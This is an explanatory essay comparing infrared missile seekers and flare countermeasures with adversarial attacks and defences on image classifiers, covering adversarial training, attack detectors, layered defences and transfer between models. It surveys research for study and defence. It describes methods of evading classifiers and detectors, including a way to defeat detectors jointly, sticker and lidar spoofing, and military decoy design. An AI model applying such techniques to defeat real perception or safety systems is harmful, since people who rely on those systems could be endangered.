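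Sunlit clouds and ground are often brighter than an aircraft. To reject them, designers divided the transparent half into spokes about as wide as the image of a distant aircraft. As the disc turns, the spokes alternately cover and uncover the whole image, so the signal flickers, 1,000 times a second in White's example. A cloud's image covers several spokes at once, so its signal flickers much less. An electronic filter keeps only signals near that frequency. This removes most of the background, but the signal from any small hot object still gets through.

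### Why a brighter flare wins

The standard flare is a stick of magnesium, Teflon and a synthetic rubber. It burns at several thousand degrees and produces a stream of glowing carbon particles. After the aircraft ejects it, the flare slows rapidly and falls away.

With two hot objects in view, a spin-scan seeker aims at a point between them, closer to the brighter one. Here, J/S is the flare's intensity divided by the aircraft's, in the wavelengths the seeker detects. If J/S is 5 and the flare is 1 degree from the aircraft, the seeker points 0.17 degrees from the flare and 0.83 from the aircraft. As the gap widens, the aircraft nears the edge of the seeker's view first, its influence on the aim fades, and the missile follows the flare. Most heat-seeking missiles cannot search for a new target in flight, so the aircraft escapes.

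To work against such a seeker, a flare has to outshine the aircraft while the two are still close together. It must separate slowly enough for the seeker to follow it, and it must burn until the aircraft is out of view. It can be conspicuous, unlike a perturbation within a small L∞ budget. The attacker's budget is the space and weight available on the aircraft, and the usual US Navy flare has to fit in a tube about 15 cm long and less than 4 cm wide.

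Because of these requirements, a flare is much hotter than an aircraft, brightens suddenly and slows down sharply. Seeker designers have used each of these differences as a discriminant, a measurable feature that separates target from decoy.

### Comparing two colours

Hotter objects radiate a larger share of their energy at short wavelengths. For an ideal radiator, or blackbody, Planck's law gives the strength of the radiation at wavelength λ and absolute temperature T:

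radiance = a / (λ⁵ × (e^(b/(λT)) − 1))

The constant b is 14,388 when λ is in micrometres (µm) and T is in kelvins (K). The constant a cancels when a seeker divides the radiance at one wavelength by the radiance at another.

Suppose the seeker measures at 2.5 and 4.5 µm, the engine's hot parts are at 800 K, and the flare burns at 2,000 K with a J/S of 5 at the longer wavelength. Signals in the table are multiples of the engine's signal at 4.5 µm.

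| Source | Signal at 2.5 µm | Signal at 4.5 µm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 0.76 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Flare at 2,000 K | 22 | 5 | 4.4 |
| The same flare at half the size | 11 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Flare of the original size at 800 K | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Engine and 2,000 K flare too close to separate | 23 | 6 | 3.8 |

Changing the flare's size changes both signals equally, so their ratio stays at 4.4. Cooling the flare to 800 K gives it the right ratio but leaves it only 37% as bright as the engine, too dim to attract the missile. It would need 13.5 times the radiating area to restore a J/S of 5. The discriminant works because a flare this small must be hot to outshine the engine. Fragile features in ordinary images lack this protection because an attacker can reverse a faint texture without giving up anything else.

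The seeker also needs a maximum ratio above which it rejects a source. If the limit is 2, a flare of the original size at 1,150 K passes and is still 1.3 times as bright as the engine. If the limit is 1.5, any flare of that size cool enough to pass is dimmer than the engine, but the seeker also rejects an engine whose hot parts are above about 1,030 K.

Real aircraft do not radiate as blackbodies, because their exhaust gases emit strongly at particular wavelengths. The hottest parts of most jet engines are also visible only from around the tail, so the aircraft's ratio depends on the viewing angle. However, many flares burn hotter than 2,000 K, which makes them easier to distinguish from aircraft.

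A seeker can measure the two bands with two detectors, or with one detector behind a reticle with two kinds of filter. Flare designers have responded with pyrophoric materials, which burn on contact with air and match an aircraft's spectrum more closely than standard flares do. According to White, they are usually less intense than standard flares, and their brightness changes with altitude and airspeed because they need oxygen from the air. They can protect aircraft that radiate relatively little, or supplement standard flares.

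Two bands give only one ratio, and a hot source next to a cool one could produce the same ratio as an engine. With a third band, the decoy must match a second ratio too. The Russian Verba missile reportedly has three infrared bands (Glover, Richardson and Barlow, *Modelling Fast Jet Infrared Countermeasures*).

### Sudden brightening and rapid slowing

A seeker can detect the jump in brightness when a flare ignites. White considers this jump too weak a sign to identify a decoy by itself, but a missile can use it to trigger other checks. A flare that brightens slowly may avoid the trigger, especially at long range, where it presumably has more time before it leaves the seeker's view. White does not consider slow flares dependable either and suggests using them with other types.

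Motion can also help a seeker distinguish a flare from an aircraft. *History of the Electro Optical Guided Missiles*, an enthusiast's compilation, lists a flare's position above or below the target and its rapid deceleration among the features that seekers can use. Suppose an aircraft flies at 200 metres per second and drag cuts a flare's forward speed to 37% of that in half a second. The flare is then about 37 metres behind, a gap of about 1 degree when viewed from 2 km to the side. Viewed from directly behind the aircraft, the two stay almost in line, so the seeker has much less movement to measure.

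*Pre-emptive Infrared Countermeasures* (Jackman, 2011) lists aerodynamic and propelled flares among the advanced types. Both can keep up with the aircraft for longer than an ordinary flare, but their wings or motor take up space that could have held burning material.

### From a single detector to an image

A spin-scan seeker receives radiation from the target throughout each turn of the disc, so an infrared jammer on the aircraft, such as a pulsing lamp, can insert a false signal at any time. If the jammer flashes during the part of the turn when the target's own signal is absent, the seeker registers a target in the opposite direction and turns away from the aircraft.

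Conical scan makes a seeker much harder to jam with a flashing lamp. A tilted mirror moves the seeker's view in a circle, so a target well off centre falls outside the view for part of each circle. The jammer would need to flash during that part to push the aim farther away, but the seeker cannot see it then. Light strong enough to scatter inside the optics can still disturb the missile, but a wide-beam lamp is far too weak for this. Newer jammers instead concentrate a laser on the missile, which requires reliable warning and accurate aim.

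A rosette-scan seeker moves a small field of view over the scene in petal-shaped loops. In the seeker that Glover and colleagues simulated, the small field is 0.2 degrees wide, which covers 7 metres at 2 km, and the whole scanned area is 5 degrees wide. Such a seeker can begin to separate a flare from an aircraft once they are about that small field's width apart, and can then check the colour and movement of each. A spin-scan seeker instead averages everything in view.

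An imaging array has a grid of detectors that view the whole scene at once, so it needs no mechanical scanning. With a fast processor, it can use shape as well as colour and motion to distinguish aircraft from flares. White expected imaging missiles to be the hardest to defeat and thought aircraft might need to use decoys and jammers together. However, a seeker that relies on image recognition may share the weaknesses of other image classifiers.

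Seekers also moved from wavelengths of 2–3 µm towards 4–5 µm, which let them detect an aircraft from any side instead of mainly from behind. The longer wavelengths also made it harder for a small, very hot source to outshine the target. In the example, the 2,000 K flare is 79 times as bright as an engine of equal size at 2.5 µm, but only 13.5 times as bright at 4.5 µm.

### Mixed salvos

An aircrew usually cannot tell which type of missile is approaching, because a passive seeker gives off no signal that would identify it. White therefore recommends releasing several kinds of decoy together and in succession. The geometry changes as the missile approaches, so a decoy that fails at 10,000 feet may work at 2,000 feet. The main disadvantage is the extra space and weight of the decoys.

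Glover and colleagues ran tests against a simulated rosette seeker with an ultraviolet guard band. The seeker compares infrared radiation at 3–5 µm with ultraviolet at 0.3–0.4 µm. Standard flares emit both, while an aircraft emits almost no ultraviolet, so the seeker rejects any source that appears in both bands. The Chinese FN-16 missile reportedly uses such a system. Spectral flares are designed to deceive these systems by emitting infrared but no ultraviolet.

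The simulation covered 924 combinations of an F/A-18 fighter's altitude (11 values) and the missile's launch direction (seven) and launch distance (12). The aircraft flew at 200 metres per second and normally released flares when its warning system detected the missile. A missile that came within 2 metres of the aircraft counted as a hit.

| Response to the missile | Share of engagements without a hit |
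|---|---|
| No flares | 30% |
| One standard flare | 50% |
| One spectral flare | 55% |
| One brighter, longer-lasting spectral flare | 72% |
| Three standard flares, 0.3 seconds apart | 88% |
| Five standard flares, 0.3 seconds apart | 97% |
| One spectral flare and a steep climb | 97% |
| Two spectral flares, one igniting 3 seconds late | 98% |

The results for standard flares are surprising, because the guard band exists to reject them. Earlier simulations of a C-130 transport found that standard flares gave inadequate protection against this type of seeker, while spectral flares gave an escape rate above 90% in various scenarios. Glover and colleagues attribute the difference to an effect they call masking. Just after release, the flare and the aircraft are too close together for the seeker to separate. Their combined radiation contains ultraviolet, so the seeker rejects both. The seeker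 would also reject the merged source in the two-colour example, because its ratio of 3.8 is much closer to the flare's than to the engine's. If new flares keep the two sources merged for long enough, the aircraft can leave the seeker's view before the seeker finds it again.

Masking exploits the defence itself, and a classifier that discards suspicious inputs could fail in the same way. To make the classifier ignore a real object, an attacker would only need to place something beside it that triggers the rejection rule.

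The size of the masking effect is uncertain. The software could not correctly reproduce the ultraviolet from a flare's burning trail, so the seeker wrongly followed the trail of a bright standard flare. Glover and colleagues dimmed the standard flares to work around this. They also left out weather and noise, and have not compared the results with live trials. The percentages weight every launch position equally, although a person firing a missile would choose a favourable one.

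Adding a second flare can help less than expected. When the aircraft released two spectral flares one second apart, 85% of engagements ended without a hit. The second flare drew the seeker's aim back towards the aircraft because it was bright and still close by. Releasing both flares at once and delaying the ignition of one raised the figure to 98%, but that pattern also lasted seven seconds instead of five, so the timing of the release may explain only part of the improvement.

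Jackman simulated two-colour versions of spin-scan and conical-scan seekers against flares from a fast jet and a C-130. Flares released around the time the missile was launched worked against most of the simulated threats, including the more advanced seekers. When Jackman weakened the flares, keeping their burn time appeared to matter more than keeping their peak intensity. This agrees with Glover and colleagues' finding that a single flare often burned out before the aircraft left the seeker's view.

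### The AIM-9P and Soviet flares

A seeker can also fail because its designers tested it against the wrong decoys. *Personal account of USAF Cold War MiG squadron* (2012), a blog post, quotes an example from an article by the aviation journalist Bill Sweetman. A former US Air Force officer recalled that in 1987 the AIM-9P version of the Sidewinder ignored American flares and went straight for the target. The officer's unit then obtained a flare dispenser from a Soviet Su-25 shot down in Afghanistan, and mechanics had it working on a MiG-21 within four hours. The same missile followed the Soviet flares.

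The officer said the Soviet flares were dirty and no two looked the same. Designers had built the AIM-9P's seeker to reject American flares, but the Soviet ones differed in burn time, intensity and separation. Simulators of Soviet surface-to-air missiles had also never quite matched the real weapons. The officer said that other equipment, still in service, had the same problem as the AIM-9P.

The speaker was probably John Manclark, since reposts of the interview also contain a remark about the MiG-23's speed that The National Interest's *Yes, U.S. Air Force Pilots Flew Russian MiG-23 Fighters (They Hated Them)* attributes to him. According to Air & Space Forces Association's *Project Constant Peg*, Manclark ran a secret programme from 1985 to 1987 in which American pilots trained against real Soviet fighters. The story is still one officer's recollection after 25 years, and it does not include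 the number of trials or how the AIM-9P recognised a flare.

The explanation is plausible. If every American flare reached full brightness within a tenth of a second, a seeker could reject anything that brightened that fast, but it would not reject a Soviet flare that took three tenths. Large differences among the Soviet flares would also make it hard to write one rule that covered them all. Designers could instead make the seeker accept only sources that closely match a known aircraft. It would then reject more unfamiliar flares, but it would also be more likely to lose a real aircraft at an unusual angle or next to a flare. Designers of classifiers trained on known attacks face a similar choice.

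A more recent miss prompted the same explanation. On 18 June 2017, a US Navy F/A-18E fired a Sidewinder at a Syrian Su-22, which released flares, and the missile missed. *Popular Mechanics* suggested that engineers had calibrated the missile for American flares instead of Soviet ones, according to Lawrence (2017) in *Why did the AIM-9X Sidewinder Miss?*, but Lawrence does not know how plausible this is. The National Interest's *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield* also attributes the miss to the flares, and says the missile was probably an AIM-9X, the newest version, which has an imaging seeker. But the Pentagon had released no details, and the two accounts disagree on the firing distance, giving 1.5 miles and half a mile. The miss is therefore weak evidence that the AIM-9P's problem persisted.

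White argues that engineers who know how a missile works can always design a decoy to defeat it, but that an air force may face many types of missile, including some it has never examined. Missile designers can eventually defeat each new decoy, and the next countermeasure usually costs more. White concludes that the critical factors are the time and money each side needs to develop a response and put it into service.

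## Training and detectors built on known attacks

Designers of missile seekers study enemy flares to find measurements that distinguish them from aircraft. Researchers who defend classifiers use known attacks similarly. In adversarial training, they attack the network while it learns and teach it the right labels for the altered images. They can also build a detector that rejects altered images. Either defence may fail against an attack its designers had not studied, as the AIM-9P's seeker failed against Soviet flares.

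### How adversarial training works

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on FGSM images in 2014. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss L over labelled images (x, y). Adversarial training replaces each image's loss with the worst loss an attacker could cause:

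minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed perturbations, such as all those with an L∞ norm of at most 8 brightness steps. The inner part of the formula is an attack on the current network, and the outer part is training. For each batch of images, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Add a random perturbation within the budget to each image.
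2. Run PGD to raise the loss. For the small images of CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven moves of 2 brightness steps each, with a total budget of 8.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, using the attacked images and their correct labels, and adjust the parameters to lower the loss.

The third step treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily in the experiments.

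The method also relies on PGD finding a perturbation nearly as harmful as the worst one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses for each image were very similar. This suggests that other gradient attacks would not do much better, though a few isolated, more harmful perturbations could still exist.

The CIFAR-10 network in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step projected gradient descent (PGD) attack.

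Training with a weaker inner attack can leave the network with no real protection. When Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images with a large budget, the network learned to classify those images correctly but had no resistance to PGD. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had found networks that did better on attacked images than on clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, which leaves a regular pattern related to that label in the image, and the network learns to classify from that pattern.

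### Why clean accuracy falls

A small example shows what adversarial training gives up. It uses the 3,072 weak pixels from the earlier calculation, each of which averages +0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, and adds one strong value that averages +2 or −2, depending on the class. All of these values have a standard deviation of 1. The table compares three linear classifiers under two attacks, one that shifts every value by 0.1 towards the wrong class and one that shifts a single value by 4.

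| Values the classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Every value shifted by 0.1 | One value shifted by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them, with the best weights for clean data | 99.97% | 13% | 86% |
| The weak values only | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| The strong value only | 97.7% | 97.1% | 2.3% |

An attacker who can shift every value by 0.1 can reverse the average of each weak value, so adversarial training against that attack reduces the weights on the weak values to zero. The classifier then loses 2 percentage points of accuracy on clean data, because the weak values contained useful information. Tsipras and colleagues used a similar example in 2019 to argue that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

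In real networks the loss of accuracy is larger. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. Where a figure was available for an ordinary network of the same design, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. These gaps are approximate because the ordinary figures come from various publications with different training methods. About a quarter of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks also used extra training data, which probably makes the CIFAR-10 gap look smaller than it is.

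### The best results so far

RobustBench publicly ranks defended networks by testing them with AutoAttack. In its April 2026 ranking for CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8 steps, an ordinary network scores 0% and Mądry and colleagues' method scores 44.0%. The leader, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), scores 73.7%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) reports 75.0% for a network that is not in the ranking. For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0%, but with a budget of only 4 steps.

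| Images and L∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Wu and colleagues | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps | Wu and colleagues | 82.5% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet, 4 steps | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

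AutoAttack does not adapt to each defence, so some of these figures may be too high. One RobustBench entry, MeanSparse, scores 75.3% under AutoAttack but 73.1% under an attack adapted to it. The ranking also contains four published defences that keep less than 2% accuracy.

Much of the progress came from larger networks and more data, which required far more computation. With ten attack moves per image, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million artificial images, whereas the original CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000. Wang and colleagues trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion images. To reduce the computation, they used shrunken images and weak attacks for most of the training, then a short final stage with full-sized images and stronger attacks. In a smaller test, the final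 stage raised accuracy under PGD from 39% to 53%.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated the limits of this approach. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data, fitted a formula to the results, and predicted that accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off at about 90%. Reaching human performance with current methods would take around 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

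In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the best network. In roughly a tenth of the images, the original label no longer matched what they saw. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that a classifier could in principle return the original label for every altered image, but that perfect score would require it to give some labels that people reject.

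### Attacks outside the training set

Adversarial training protects only against perturbations in the set S, or ones that resemble them. The simplest way for an attacker to leave the set is to use a larger budget. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), the best CIFAR-10 network is 58% accurate against attacks with a budget of 8 steps and 27% accurate with 16. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier with a budget of 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply against attacks just beyond that budget.

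An attacker can also use a different norm from the one used in training. Wang and colleagues list the accuracy of several ImageNet networks trained only against L∞ attacks of 4 steps. The L1 norm in the table is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

| Network | L∞ norm of 4 steps | L2 norm of 2 | L1 norm of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-L | 48.9% | 39.5% | 14.7% |
| Swin-B | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
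| ConvNeXt-L with a modified first stage | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| Wang and colleagues' largest network | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The L1 attack makes a small total change to the image, but it can concentrate that change on a few pixels and alter them completely. Its L1 norm is limited to 75. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 4 steps gives an L1 norm of about 2,360, more than 30 times that limit. A partial-band jammer also gains from concentrating its power.

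The last two rows show that protection can partly carry over to other norms. Scale helped in Wang and colleagues' work, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that small changes in network design improved robustness to unseen norms even more than to the norm used in training. But the largest network still loses about a third of its accuracy when the attack changes from L∞ to L1. *Auto-ART* (2026) recommends testing with several norms because a good score on one can hide a failure on another.

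Changes of position, lighting or colour are further from the training set. Brightening a photograph by a tenth of the brightness scale changes every pixel value by about 25 steps, three times the CIFAR-10 budget, but people would still recognise everything in it. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by about a tenth of their width. Choosing the worst combination for each image reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to a few per cent, and adversarial training against L∞ attacks hardly helped.

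Stickers are outside the set too, because they change some pixels by far more than 8 steps. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) found that standard adversarial training and randomised smoothing had little effect against three well-known physical attacks, including the altered stop sign. The paper then describes networks trained against small rectangles placed anywhere in the image, each filled with a pattern chosen to raise the loss. These networks resisted the physical attacks well, although the attacks used shapes other than rectangles. Training therefore works better when the set S describes what a real attacker can do.

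Training a classifier on several kinds of attack may not protect it well against all of them, because the defences they require can conflict. In the linear example, a classifier has to rely on the strong value to withstand a small shift in every value, but on the weak ones to withstand a large shift in a single value, so no choice of weights does well against both. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that such conflicts occur in a similar simple model. When they trained digit classifiers against L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together, accuracy reached only about 50%, partly because the L∞ training produced networks with misleading gradients, which weakened the other attacks during training.

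A mixed salvo of flares exploits the same problem in seekers, because a rule that defeats one decoy can help another.

### Detecting altered images

Detecting that an image has been attacked seems easier than labelling it correctly. Some researchers trained a second network to tell attacked images from clean ones, or added an "attacked" class to the classifier. Others looked for statistical differences in the pixels or in the network's internal values.

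Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten such detectors. They treated the classifier and the detector as a single network with one extra class. Suppose the detector's score D is positive when it flags an image, and the classifier's highest score is a positive number Z. The extra class then gets the score:

(1 + D) × Z

This is higher than Z exactly when the detector flags the image. The attacker can therefore run an ordinary targeted attack on the combined network, aiming for any wrong class except the extra one. If the attack succeeds, the image fools the classifier and passes the detector.

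Five of the ten detectors gave no extra protection against attacks designed in this way, three gave a little, and two worked only on simple images. Even against a good attack that ignored the detector, six performed much worse than their designers had believed. The detectors relied on statistical differences that were side effects of particular attacks, and an attacker could easily remove them.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a general limit. Suppose a system with a detector handles an image x under a budget of 16 steps. This means that it accepts x itself and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every version of x within 16 steps. The system can then be turned into a classifier that needs no rejection but withstands only 8 steps:

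1. Take an image z that an attacker has moved by up to 8 steps from x.
2. Search all images within 8 steps of z for one that the system accepts.
3. Return the label the system gives to that image.

The search always succeeds, because the system accepts x, which is within 8 steps of z. Any other image the search finds is within 8 + 8 = 16 steps of x, so if the system accepts it, its label must be correct.

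The argument also works in reverse. A classifier that withstands changes of 8 steps can become a detector for changes of 16 steps by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled image within 8 steps. If an attacker changes an image by up to 16 steps, the image halfway between the original and the altered one is within 8 steps of both and has the correct label, so the altered image must either have that label too or be rejected. The option to reject therefore lets the defender withstand changes twice as large, but no larger, which corresponds to 6 dB more attacker power.

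Neither construction is practical, since a CIFAR-10 image has about 10³⁷⁸⁰ neighbours within 8 steps. But the proof can be used to check published claims. If a detector handled 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 16 steps, a classifier with 90% accuracy at 8 steps would have to exist, and the best one known scores 75%. Tramèr applied this check to more than a dozen published detectors. The claims for most of them implied classifiers far better than any researchers had built, so the tests had probably used weak attacks.

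The limit applies when the attacker knows the detector and can make any change within the budget. A secret might help, but the attacker can average over the possible secrets, as with keyed classifiers. False alarms are also a problem, because a detector that wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary images would reject one about every three seconds on a camera that takes 30 frames per second, which is too often for a car to stop each time.

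### Features that are costly to fake

Two-colour seekers also depend on a feature of known decoys, but changing that feature makes the decoy less effective, because a flare cool enough to have the right colour is too dim. The detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated measured features that an attacker could change without making the attack fail.

Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari draws a related distinction between images and malware in Communications of the ACM. An attacker can do "basically whatever he wants" with pixels, but the instructions in a malicious program have specific meanings, and changing them may stop the program from working. This constraint protects a malware classifier only if the classifier relies on what the program does. An attacker can usually add bytes that never run, so a classifier that counts bytes relies on a feature that is easy to change.

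Adversarial training favours features that are hard to change, but it measures that difficulty with a norm. In the linear example, reversing the strong value takes a shift of more than 2, while reversing a weak one takes just over 0.05. The strong value is therefore harder to reverse for an attacker who must keep every change small, but it may be the easiest to reverse with a sticker, because it occupies only one place.

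Some researchers hope that adversarial training leads networks to use the same features as people. Andrew Ilyas, one of the researchers behind the relabelling experiments, told *Communications of the ACM* that this could prevent other unexpected failures. Bartoldson and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, in which perturbations fooled people more easily if they had been built against a robust network. However, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examines four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and 17 others from RobustBench, and argues that robust networks do not necessarily sort images as people do.

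Shape is a promising feature for checking how road signs are classified. Stickers on a stop sign leave its eight-sided outline intact, so a system that measured the outline separately could flag an octagon classified as a speed limit sign. To get past this check, the attacker would have to cover or extend the edges of the sign, which takes more material and is easier to see. But if another neural network measures the outline, the attacker may be able to fool that network with a pattern near the edge.

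Motion is less useful here than against flares, because a sticker moves exactly as the sign does. Checking for consistency over time may not help either. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers succeeded in 84.8% of video frames. If errors were independent between frames, a majority vote over nine frames would choose the wrong label more than 99% of the time. Such checks work better against attacks that succeed only briefly.

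The best evidence for using features that are hard to fake comes from lidar. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) studied attackers who could add about 200 false points to a lidar's view. A real car close ahead returns around ten times as many points, but learned detectors also accept sparse cars, because distant or partly hidden cars look sparse, so about 80% of the attacks succeeded. The paper's defence relies on solid cars blocking laser pulses. A supposed nearby car is probably false if the lidar receives echoes from behind it, or if it is sparse with nothing in front of it. This check reduced the success rate to 5.5%, and a network that learned from similar information reduced it to 2.3%.

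To pass the check, an attacker must fill in a car's whole outline, so that no pulse appears to go through it. The equipment Sun and colleagues considered could not do this, but three years later Sato and colleagues could make a complete false car appear to an older lidar. Such a car would probably pass, since the false echoes would replace the real ones from behind it. Better lasers and electronics had made the feature much easier to imitate.

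## Layered defences and shared failures

A check that an attacker can beat may still be worth having, because an attack on a system with several checks has to get past all of them. Engineers usually combine anti-jamming measures for this reason. The benefit depends on whether the checks fail against different attacks, and the same attack often works on different learned models.

### The arithmetic of layers

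Suppose a system has three detectors that each miss 10% of attacks, and it rejects any input that at least one of them flags. If the misses are independent, all three miss an attack with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a weakness common to all three detectors. Let c be the share of such attacks, q each detector's miss rate on the remaining attacks, and n the number of detectors:

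share of attacks that get through = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

With c = 5% and q = 5.3%, each detector still misses 10% of attacks overall, so testing the detectors one at a time gives the same results as before. But 5.01% of attacks now get past all the detectors, 50 times as many as before. Adding more detectors with the same weakness cannot bring this figure below 5%.

Even that figure holds only if attackers hit the weakness by chance. An attacker who knows about it will use it every time, so if half the attempts come from such attackers, at least half of all attempts will succeed.

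False alarms add up as well. If each of the three detectors wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs, independently of the others, the system rejects 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of them. The defender can reduce false alarms by requiring more detectors to agree. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) covers three simple rules for combining detector decisions, called OR, AND and k-out-of-n. The table applies them to the three detectors.

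| The system rejects an input if | Attacks that get through, independent misses | Attacks that get through, shared weakness | Ordinary inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any detector flags it (OR) | 0.1% | 5.0% | 3% |
| At least two flag it | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| All three flag it (AND) | 27% | 19% | 0.0001% |

The OR rule stops far more attacks than a majority vote when the detectors miss attacks independently. When they share a weakness, it stops only slightly more, and it still causes a hundred times as many false alarms.

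### Why military layers can fail separately

The Joint Tactical Information Distribution System (JTIDS), a US military data link, combines direct sequence, frequency hopping and time hopping, according to Scholtz. In time hopping, the sender transmits short pulses at seemingly random intervals, and the processing gain is the average spacing of the pulses divided by their width. The gains of the three methods multiply, so a link that transmits a tenth of the time, hops among 50 channels and uses 32 chips per bit has a total gain of 10 × 50 × 32 = 16,000, or 42 dB. A jammer that always finds the right channel removes only the factor of 50, leaving a gain of 320, or 25 dB.

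The three methods in such a link can still share weaknesses. If one secret key generates all three patterns, an enemy who steals it removes the whole 42 dB. A signal strong enough to overload the receiver's input also defeats all three.

Radar defences can reinforce one another when countering one leaves a jammer more exposed to another. A jammer that spreads its power over 200 MHz to beat frequency agility loses 23 dB against a receiver that admits 1 MHz, and sidelobe cancellation might remove another 20 dB. The enemy can avoid the cancellation by jamming from the target, but a monopulse radar can then use the jamming signal to find the target's direction.

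A seeker can also combine two kinds of sensor. The Rolling Airframe Missile, which warships use against anti-ship missiles, can home on both its target's radar transmissions and its heat. In a seeker that combines active radar with infrared, the infrared sensor responds to flares, which reflect little radar energy, and the radar responds to chaff, which gives off almost no heat. An aircraft can release both, but they slow down and fall at different rates, so a seeker that requires the two sensors to agree on the target's position may reject them. Carrying chaff also leaves less room for flares.

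Layers that measure different physical properties can still fail together if their designers relied on the same incomplete evidence for all of them. The AIM-9P missile reportedly followed Soviet flares because its designers had built it to reject American ones. Separate checks on brightness, timing and motion could all have failed against Soviet flares if the designers had set every threshold using American flares. Learned models trained on similar data have the same problem.

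### Transfer between models

The main reason to doubt that two learned models are separate layers is transfer, where an input altered to fool one model also fools another. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes how researchers first found that an altered input could fool networks trained on different data, and later that it could fool different kinds of machine-learning model. Attacks that aim for any wrong answer transfer much better than attacks that aim for a particular one. Two fooled models may therefore give different wrong answers, so a system that compares their answers can catch some attacks that fool both.

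Attacks tend to transfer well between models of similar design. In tests on medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that attacks built on one vision transformer fooled others 91–93% of the time. The rate was 72–82% between convolutional networks, an older design that combines neighbouring pixels.

Mixing model designs helps, but not reliably. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested patches made to stop convolutional networks from recognising people. The patches fooled vision transformers between 40% and more than 99% of the time, depending on the amount of training data and the training method.

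*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) compares many attack methods on the same models. A standard attack built on four convolutional networks fooled four transformers 32–68% of the time. A more advanced method, built on just one convolutional network, fooled the same transformers 75–89% of the time. A low transfer rate may therefore mean only that the attack was weak.

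### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of each, and measured the average L2 norm of the successful perturbations.

Feature squeezing, the first combination, classifies an image along with simplified copies of it and flags the image if the answers differ too much. One copy has fewer colour levels, which removes small changes to many pixels. Another is smoothed, which removes large changes to a few pixels. The two methods are meant to cover each other's gaps. On handwritten digits, the attack needed a perturbation with a norm of 1.38 to succeed against an undefended network, 3.86 against colour reduction alone and 4.76 against the combination. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.21, 0.95 and 0.60. The combination can hardly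 be weaker than colour reduction alone, so the attack on colour reduction probably missed smaller perturbations that would have worked.

The second combination pairs a general classifier with specialists that each distinguish only some of the classes. The defence relies on an attacker being unable to fool all of them at once. He et al. built digit images that the general classifier and every relevant specialist assigned to the same wrong class, using perturbations with a norm of 2.50.

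The third combination used three unrelated CIFAR-10 detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. It raised the perturbation norm needed for a successful attack only from 0.11 to 0.18, equivalent to about 4 dB more attacker power. The researchers also built attacks against one detector at a time and tested them on the others.

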